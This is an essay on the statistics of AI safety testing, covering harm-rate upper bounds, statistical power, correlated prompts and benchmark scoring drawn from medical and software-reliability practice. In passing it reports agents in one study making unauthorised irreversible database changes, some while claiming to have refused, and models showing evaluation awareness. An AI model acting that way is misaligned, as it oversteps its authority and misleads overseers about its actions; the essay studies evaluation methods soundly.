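# Combining Mixed Safety Evaluations of AI Models, and What "No Evidence of Harm" Justifies

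## What "no evidence of harm" can mean

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger before release and publish the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. System cards often contain a sentence such as "we observed no harmful outputs", though real examples tend to be a little more specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has two in one paragraph about hacking. Anthropic sees "no indication" that the model "can develop novel offensive capabilities", and it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards).

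How much weight such a sentence can bear depends on what the testers did, and there are four quite different possibilities.

"No evidence of harm" can mean that nobody has looked for harm. In April 2020 the World Health Organization stated that there was no evidence that antibodies from a first COVID-19 infection protected people against a second. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that this could mean either that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not looked yet. In the first case there is probably no immunity, but the second leaves the question open.

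"No evidence of harm" can also mean that the study was too small to detect the harm. If a model gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand prompts, a tester who tries 50 prompts will see no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

With more prompts, the tester can make the stronger claim that the harm rate lies below a stated upper bound. The harm rate is the share of trials (prompts, runs or uses) in which a harmful outcome occurs under stated conditions and scoring. The upper bound is the highest harm rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, usually 95 percent. When testers find no harm, the bound for a given confidence level depends only on the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates it for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful outcome,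 the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or about one in 174.

Finally, "no evidence of harm" may mean that the harm rate is below a level that somebody accepted in advance. Tests can't determine that level, so someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, preferably before seeing the results. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which states that the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour, "satisfied required launch thresholds". The quoted phrase doesn't specify the thresholds. thezvi also notes that, in the same release, Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds for more severe risks.

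Kaur wants laboratories to publish the upper bound instead of "no harmful outputs were observed". That would at least let readers know which of these statements they are getting. They can seldom work this out now. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. Kaur, who writes from a security firm's research lab, calls this review preliminary.

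### What safety evaluations test

A safety evaluation is any planned test or study of whether an AI model can do harm, tends to do harm, or helps people do harm. The field's basic distinction is between capabilities and propensities, which *Safe for Whom?* (2025) defines as what models can do and how they tend to behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. A test that finds no harmful propensity therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, and a user who finds the right trick may still get the instructions out of it.

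Testers mostly have to study capabilities through proxies. They won't check whether an amateur with an AI model can really build a bioweapon, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, which is the substitute that Google DeepMind describes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Righetti that a model that fails such an exam is probably safe with respect to that risk, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be able to answer biology questions but not guide a novice through laboratory work. The reassurance from a failed exam also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out what a model can do, because a capable model can fail if it is prompted badly.

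A safety result for a model without safeguards may not hold for the same model with them. Safeguards include the model's training to refuse requests and the filters that a company places around it. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is compatible with the company's statement about jailbreaks earlier in the same document, because that statement concerns the safeguards.

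Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with conventional tools alone. A model could score well on a biology exam and give no uplift, because its users could have found the same material with a search engine. Harm to users themselves is also hard to detect by testing the model alone. *Safe for Whom?* points out that most tests cover isolated prompts and responses, without accounting for who is asking and why.

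A single system card may cover many kinds of evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists jailbreaks, mental health, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users as separate entries on its contents page, among many others. "No evidence of harm" for the whole card would cover a dozen or more unlike studies, which may not all be informative.

### Five terms with numbers

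A study has a null result when it does not detect the harm or difference it looked for. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts is a null result, and so is a comparison of two models in which the testers could not tell the harm rates apart.

A harm rate can be calculated per prompt or per response. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, and for four of them the model produced something more harmful than a standard refusal, a harm rate of 1.2 percent per prompt. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate that rate.

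A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data. For four prompts in 328, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent, or from about one prompt in 300 to one in 32. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. This differs a little from saying that this particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it.

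Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and its successor to 0.5 percent. Kaur calculates that a comparison on AdvBench's 520 prompts has only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Reaching the customary 80 percent would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Across eight well-known test sets, power ranged from 14.9 to 59.3 percent. These figures depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, and several of the same sets have adequate power when harms are more frequent. Still, low power is easy to find in practice. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that act through software tools, had about 252 runs of each model in each condition, which gave it 80 percent power only for differences of 10 to 13 percentage points or more.

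Heterogeneity means differences between studies' results, beyond chance, that come from differences in what they tested and how. If a model's harm rate were 1 percent everywhere, most tests of 1,000 prompts would produce between 4 and 16 harmful answers, so nobody should draw conclusions from a 6 on one test and a 13 on another. If one test produced 2 and another 80, chance could not explain the difference, and the average of 4.1 percent would describe neither test. Some test sets also measure different kinds of things. Among Kaur's eight, one uses harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Reviewers have to examine heterogeneity first, before they pool studies.

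### Absence of evidence

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. When they compare two treatments, they usually calculate a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the treatments were equally good. By convention they call the result "not significant" when P is above 5 percent. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note in the British Medical Journal, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling such trials "negative". The word suggests that the researchers have shown there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to show one.

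Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial needed 1,800 patients, according to a sample-size calculation, but the researchers enrolled only 100. This gave it a 5 percent chance of reaching significance if the difference that doctors cared about was real. That is about the lowest chance possible, because a test at the 5 percent threshold comes out significant 5 percent of the time even when there is no difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

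A real effect can also be missed across many small trials. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but the combined results showed a 22 percent fall in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the long delay in recognising the drugs' value on the many non-significant results.

In those cases the misreading deprived patients of a useful treatment. When the question is about a hazard, the same misreading leaves people exposed to it. Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is evidence for it, but they doubted that a lack of evidence could justify inaction over public health risks such as pesticide residues in drinking water. They advise anyone who hears "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. If there is, the next thing to look for is an estimate of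 the size of the effect, with its interval.

Researchers still often ignore this advice. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) read the abstracts of 50 trials with non-significant main results, published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2020, after a widely cited warning from the American Statistical Association. Of these abstracts, 28 (56 percent) concluded that the treatments did not differ, 19 (38 percent) stressed only that the result was not significant, two favoured one of the treatments, and one acknowledged uncertainty. Although 48 of the 50 abstracts gave a confidence interval, the researchers generally did not use that information in their conclusions.

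For example, researchers compared a procedure that widens narrowed heart arteries with a sham procedure in 230 patients. They planned the trial to detect a 30-second gain in exercise time and measured a gain of 16.6 seconds, with an interval from a loss of 8.9 seconds to a gain of 42. They concluded in the abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo would, although a 30-second gain was well inside the interval.

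The 56 percent measures how conclusions were worded, not how many were wrong. Hemming and colleagues read only abstracts and did not check whether each interval excluded effects that would matter to patients, so some of the 28 may have been right to say that there was no difference.

### When a clean result does count

Taken literally, the title of Altman and Bland's note is too strong. If a test would probably have found a harm but didn't, that is a reason to believe the harm is absent. The reason is stronger the less likely that result would be if the harm were present. By Kaur's figures, a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would answer 520 independent prompts without a single harmful answer only 0.5 percent of the time, so that result nearly rules out that rate. The chance of the same result is 59.4 percent at a harm rate of 0.1 percent and 94.9 percent at 0.01 percent, so it is weak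 evidence against a rate of 0.1 percent and almost no evidence against 0.01 percent.

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, applied this reasoning to 169 non-significant results that six medical journals published in 2021. For each result they calculated a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and the effect the researchers had planned to detect. The data fit no effect more than 100 times better in 52.1 percent of cases, and fit the planned effect better in only 8.9 percent. So more than half of these supposedly inconclusive results were close to decisive, but the P values barely helped to identify which ones.

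However, the comparison is with the planned effect, and Hemming and colleagues note that planners tend to aim for effects much larger than those trials later find. A result may therefore be decisive evidence against a large effect but provide little evidence against a small one. This matters for safety because even a small effect can be too much when the harm is severe.

The quality of the search matters as well as its size. Around 2010, virologists were looking for XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. One team examined blinded samples, found no infection, and put "absence of evidence" in its paper's title. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, by a retrovirus specialist, called that wording too modest and the result firm evidence of absence.

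To find out whether a test would have caught a harm in an AI model, testers can run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the harmful property, and count how often they detect the problem. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a good rate can mislead if the model under test can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This ability, called evaluation awareness, seems to be growing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

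Philosophers disagree about whether a high chance of detection is necessary. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, observes that geologists who study the distant past reason from missing evidence even where they would expect little of it to survive. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That defence seems reasonable for a research programme, but it is much less useful to someone who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

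### Where the evidence comes from

Automated benchmarks give a model a fixed set of prompts and score its answers. They are cheap to run at scale, which helps with statistical power, but they cover only the prompts that somebody thought to include. Red-teamers try to break the model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes both methods and reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

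Controlled trials compare people who have a model with people who do not, and come closest to measuring uplift directly, but they are slow and usually small. Observation after release covers many real users, but harm that happens outside the developer's systems may never be recorded. Reaching a single conclusion about a model requires combining these different kinds of results, as reviewers of drugs and chemicals have done with their own evidence for decades.

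## Why testing can limit a risk but not prove its absence

Suppose testers send a model n prompts and get no harmful answers. If the true harm rate is p, each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, all n answers are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. The 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which it equals 5 percent, so the testers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p.

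The exact bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. More such operations would lower the bound, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

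For AdvBench's 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58 percent, close to the exact bound of 0.57 percent. At a harm rate of 0.57 percent, a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about 57,000 harmful replies a day.

The figure of 57,000 harmful replies a day is an upper bound at 95 percent confidence, so it is a poor estimate of the actual number. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation instead, in which analysts start from a prior (a spread of belief over the possible rates) and update it with the data. The result then depends heavily on the prior. If analysts start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 520 prompts with no harmful replies give an expected rate of one in 522, or about 19,000 harmful replies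 a day. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, they get half that. The paper therefore favours priors that contain real information about the risk.

Bounds also mislead when people add them up. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. Suppose testers try 520 prompts in each of 20 harm categories and see no harmful responses. The rule gives a bound of about 0.6 percent for each category, and the 20 bounds add up to 11.5 percent. But if the true rates added up to that much, getting no harmful responses across all the prompts would be almost impossible. The correct bound on the sum is also about 0.6 percent.

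### How often a harmful model passes

The same formula can be used in reverse to calculate how often a model with a known harm rate would pass a test without a single harmful answer. Kaur does this for several rates and test sizes.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
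| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass that test about one time in eight. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to get the chance of a false pass below 5 percent at that rate. A model still passes 37 percent of the time when the test is just big enough to produce one harmful answer on average.

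Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured false passes in AI agents that could change a simulated company's database. Khurdi ran each of 20 tasks at least eight times on each of nine models. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded any irreversible change outside the agent's authority. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board to approve a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that failure rate, a tester who ran the task once would have an 84 percent chance of seeing no failure, and would need 18 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

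In Khurdi's development set, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once, and a single run missed the problem 80 percent of the time on average. Khurdi had reserved a second set to confirm the findings, and there a single run missed the problem 57.5 percent of the time, but Khurdi considers that set's five such combinations too few to confirm anything. None of the five produced damage on every run, so a tester could not rely on one run to reveal any of these problems.

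### How far a clean result should change a belief

Let p₁ be a worrying harm rate and p₀ a lower, acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, meaning no harm in n independent tests, is its probability at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate, or ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ. Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the worrying rate rather than the acceptable one by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

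In this example, a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, and the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying one. If the worrying rate is 1 percent, a model with that rate is 0.073 times as likely to pass as one with the acceptable rate, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of the worrying rate at about 7 percent. If the worrying rate is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance only falls to 44 percent. At 0.01 percent, the ratio is 0.97 and the person learns almost nothing. For small rates, the ratio is roughly e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)), where n is the number of prompts, p₁ is the worrying rate and p₀ is the acceptable one. It approaches 1 as the rates shrink, because both kinds of model would almost certainly pass.

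Kaur rearranges this formula to find how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds by a chosen factor. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1 percent, but 46,049 at 0.01 percent. Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials and requires only that a clean result halve the odds. On those assumptions, no feasible benchmark can provide enough evidence when the harm rate is below about one in 72,000.

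The arithmetic is correct, but the boundary depends on the trial budget and the size of shift that Kaur chose. With a budget of a million trials, the boundary would be ten times lower. Requiring a tenfold shift would raise it to about one in 22,000, and the ideal requirement depends on how much harm releasing a dangerous model would do. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because the rates are mostly unmeasured.

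Another of Kaur's findings is easier to misread. According to the abstract, a clean benchmark above a certain harm rate is "the *stronger* of the two possible observations", outweighing a single reproduced failure. In Kaur's example, with 520 prompts, a worrying rate of 1 percent and an acceptable rate of 0.5 percent, both results are evidence of safety. The worrying rate predicts about five harmful answers and the acceptable rate two or three, so a single harmful answer also favours the acceptable rate. Its likelihood ratio, worrying rate to acceptable rate, is 0.146, compared with 0.073 for no harmful answers. A reader of the abstract would naturally assume that the failure is evidence of danger, but one harmful answer in 520 is evidence of danger only when the worrying rate is below about 0.27 percent, if the acceptable rate is still half the worrying rate. Kaur does mention this change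 of direction in the body of the preprint.

The comparison also applies only to rates. One reproducible example practically settles whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, and a clean benchmark result for a rare harm is barely relevant to that question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that testing can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, since a model that fails a task in testing may still be able to do it.

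*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) treats absence as a statistical hypothesis to test. Evaluators set a threshold success rate in advance and check whether the results rule out a rate at or above it. "Absent" then means "rarer than the threshold", a claim that data can support. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests with too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

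Their method can also reduce the number of trials. In a sequential test, evaluators update the likelihood ratio after each trial and stop when it crosses a preset limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But they also correct for testing many capabilities at once, which makes the tests longer. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and each has a 5 percent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is about 40 percent. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a threshold of one in 1,000, each test would then need 5,296 clean trials instead of 2,995.

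### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent trial. But benchmark builders often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

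Suppose 520 prompts fall into 20 families of 26, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 3.5, so the prompts carry about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from family to family. That model gives an upper bound of about 1.2 percent, twice the figure for 520 independent prompts. Under it, an AI model with a true harm rate of 1 percent would pass about 8 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent if the prompts were independent. If the correlation were 1, testers would have only 20 independent trials, and the bound would be 14 percent.

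A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, since Khurdi measured about 0.21 across 100 combinations of model and task. At 0.21, ten runs of one task give about as much information about the overall damage rate as three or four runs of separate tasks. Repeating a task is still worthwhile because a single run often misses damage in that task, but it doesn't replace testing new tasks. The problem is worse with human testers. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100. None of the nine developer documents Kaur reviewed contains the information needed to correct for correlation.

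### From the test to real use

A clean test puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for inputs like those tested. A model might do harm only when it receives one kind of request. If such requests are very rare in the test but make up most of real use, the model can easily pass and then harm most of its users. Kaur uses a similar argument to show that a test result puts no upper limit on harm in use without a linking assumption about how the test inputs relate to the real ones.

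The figure of 57,000 harmful replies a day depends on the implausible linking assumption that all ten million requests are harmful ones like those in AdvBench. If only one request in 1,000 is like that and the rest never lead to harm, the ceiling falls to 57 a day. If some of the rest are dangerous in ways that AdvBench doesn't cover, the true number could be much higher. The test can't show which of these assumptions is correct.

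Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They might still represent what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

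Developers can narrow the gap by testing on real queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to do this that also gets more information from each query. The researchers estimate the probability that each query brings out the harmful behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only counting harmful answers. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the much larger number that a model will receive after release. In principle, this could cover billions of queries, far more than anyone could test in advance. The researchers suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, and they hope past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. That is still a linking assumption, but it is more reasonable than treating every user as an attacker. The extrapolation adds another assumption, and it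 could still miss a rare failure that no test query comes close to triggering.

A test that closely matches how a model is used can stop matching after release. Barnett and Thiergart give an example involving GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In an early test, it could exploit only 5 percent of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of software flaw) it was given. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that help a model work through a task. With it, the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result was a fair measure of the model with its original setup, but a very bad guide to what someone else could do with it later.

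Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the harm rate for one model, tested under one procedure and scored in one way. They object to applying that bound to procedures that nobody has tried.

Changing a model raises a similar problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that repairing a fault found in testing may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure before they can be confident that it is at least as reliable as before. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, another repair was as likely to make the software worse as better. The same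 caution seems right when a developer retrains a model to remove a harmful behaviour, because the clean results from before the retraining came from a different model.

### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about computers that control aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. A commonly quoted requirement for passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict requirement is not unreasonable, because even at that rate, one such system would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

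Testing cannot demonstrate reliability like this. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers at NASA would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

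Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The exception doesn't apply to a popular language model, which engineers can test quickly but which receives an enormous number of requests. By the rule of three, to show that a model will give at most one harmful reply on average over a given number of requests, testers need three times that many trials without a harmful reply. For ten million requests a day and one harmful reply a year, that is about 11 billion trials.

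Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a Bayesian argument. If engineers start with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50 percent chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, they would first have to observe a billion such hours. They can test less only if they start out confident, and then most of their final confidence comes from what they already believed. For example, if they test for 1,000 hours and want even odds of a million hours without failure, they must already believe in something close to those odds before the test.

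A company's track record gives such a belief only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked n times out of n. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the expected chance that it works the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes out of ten there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is questionable when every product is meant to do more than the last. In their analysis, adding test results to a good record increases confidence, but not dramatically.

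Very reliable software can exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in 1990. But it is hard to know how reliable such software is before it has been in use for a very long time.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. They denied having set the fixed numerical limit that some readers had assumed. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how many tests they can run, and faster computers had made it possible to run many more. But once engineers can run enormous numbers of tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy and correctly recognises a failure.

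AI testers already have this problem. In Khurdi's study, models from one family made the forbidden change while saying they had refused. A grader who read only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe refusals, and more runs of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the true harm rate after 520 apparently clean prompts rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.1 percent.

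Another response is to design the system so that its software doesn't have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for an AI model would be safeguards that keep working when the model fails, though these need their own tests.

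### What clean tests do establish

Kaur wrote the preprint partly to argue that safety testing is still useful. Even small tests are informative about common harms. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in ten has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 29 independent prompts. For a rate of one in 100, meeting the same standard takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight test sets in Kaur's review are larger than that. Tests of this size are valuable when the harm is frequent and each instance does limited damage, because most of the total damage then comes from rates that they can rule out.

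Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is also much easier than showing that one model is safer than another. AdvBench has too few prompts to reliably detect an improvement from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a developer whose model gives no harmful responses on it can still claim that the model's harm rate on such prompts is probably below 1 percent.

Small tests can find serious problems too, as long as the problems are not very rare. Khurdi used only 208 to 224 runs for each of the held-out and frontier models, and found unauthorised changes in every model family in the study.

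## Automated benchmarks and why their results disagree

Every upper bound on a harm rate is calculated from a count of harmful answers. An automated benchmark uses software to produce that count. The software sends a fixed set of prompts to the model under particular settings, such as a limit on answer length. A judge, usually another program, grades each answer. A threshold turns the grades into "harmful" or "not harmful", and the score is the proportion of answers in one of those categories.

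Kaur points out that the resulting harm rate depends both on the model and on how the testers prompted it, sampled its answers and scored them, so the rate can change even when the model stays the same.

### Toxicity scores

Tests for toxic language, such as insults and hate speech, are a good example. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Each model continued each opening 25 times. Perspective API, an automatic classifier that Google offered to websites for moderating comments, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader was to find it toxic. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. One of their main results for each model was the proportion of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

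That proportion depends heavily on the number of tries. If each continuation had an independent 1 percent chance of being toxic, 22 percent of prompts would produce a toxic continuation within 25 tries, but only 1 percent would in one try. The proportion also depends on the threshold, because a continuation that scores 0.6 counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

The classifier that scores the outputs can also change without the testers doing anything. Perspective's developers frequently retrain it to fix weaknesses and biases. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored all the models in HELM, a widely respected and regularly updated benchmark, with a recent version of Perspective, and the ranking of well-known models changed. Researchers who compared their own models with older published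 scores may therefore have measured a change in the classifier rather than a difference between models.

Freezing the classifier would not be a good solution, because ideas about what is toxic change over time and differ between cultures. Researchers can rescore all the models' answers with one version of the classifier, but only if they have the answers themselves and not just the published scores.

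Newer tests use harder material. *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes three. ToxiGen uses subtle hate speech because older classifiers relied too much on whether a text mentioned a minority group. LifeTox covers harmful advice that contains no offensive words. ToxicChat consists of real queries to chatbots, and classifiers trained on earlier collections of harmful text do poorly on it.

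*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that the usual judge for open-ended answers in general is now another language model. This judge can apply a detailed written definition of harm. But companies also update language models, so testers can run into the same problem they had with Perspective.

### Prompts, settings and judges

Two safety benchmarks may contain very different prompts. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five public benchmarks by meaning and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Median prompt length was between 55 and 136 characters in three of the benchmarks and more than 700 in the other two. A model that refuses blunt requests but mishandles long scenarios could do well on the three with short prompts and badly on the other two.

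Unintended differences in test setup can change a model's safety score. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and had to discard 2,000 answers because the service had used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras also accessed Gemini 3 Pro through several providers. One provider cut off long answers, and 3.0 percent of the multiple-choice answers obtained through it were unreadable, compared with 0.6 percent through Google's own cloud service. The study counted unreadable answers as wrong, so the choice of provider could make the same model look less safe.

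The choice of judge can matter more. Searching for typical phrases is a simple way to detect refusals, but it can mistake a model's long reasoning for partial compliance. Gringras calculated that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Language models are better judges, though they don't always agree. When GPT-5.2 rescored 198 answers, its agreement with the original scores (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was above 0.9 for multiple-choice tests of bias and truthfulness, but only 0.49 for a test of whether models refuse the right requests.

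Scores also depend on what the judge is told about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, a language model rated answers to questions about health and money at about 5 out of 7, or "safe", when given no information about the user. It rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when given a description of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not formally validate the judge against human ratings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

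Some scoring thresholds hide minor failures completely. ODCV-Bench tests whether AI agents break rules to meet performance targets, and several language models grade the severity of each violation. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that violations with a median grade of 1 or 2 do not count towards the benchmark's misalignment rate. An agent that committed a grade-2 violation on every run would therefore have a misalignment rate of zero.

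### Answer format and surrounding software

Gringras measured the effect of answer format with 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Five models answered each version twice, once directly and once by combining three attempts into a single answer, giving 4,400 answers. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers on the three safety tests and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

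| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Changing the question format shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points and could change which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.6 57.1 to 42.1 percent in multiple choice, but Opus outscored GPT-5.2 75.0 to 60.0 percent on open-ended questions.

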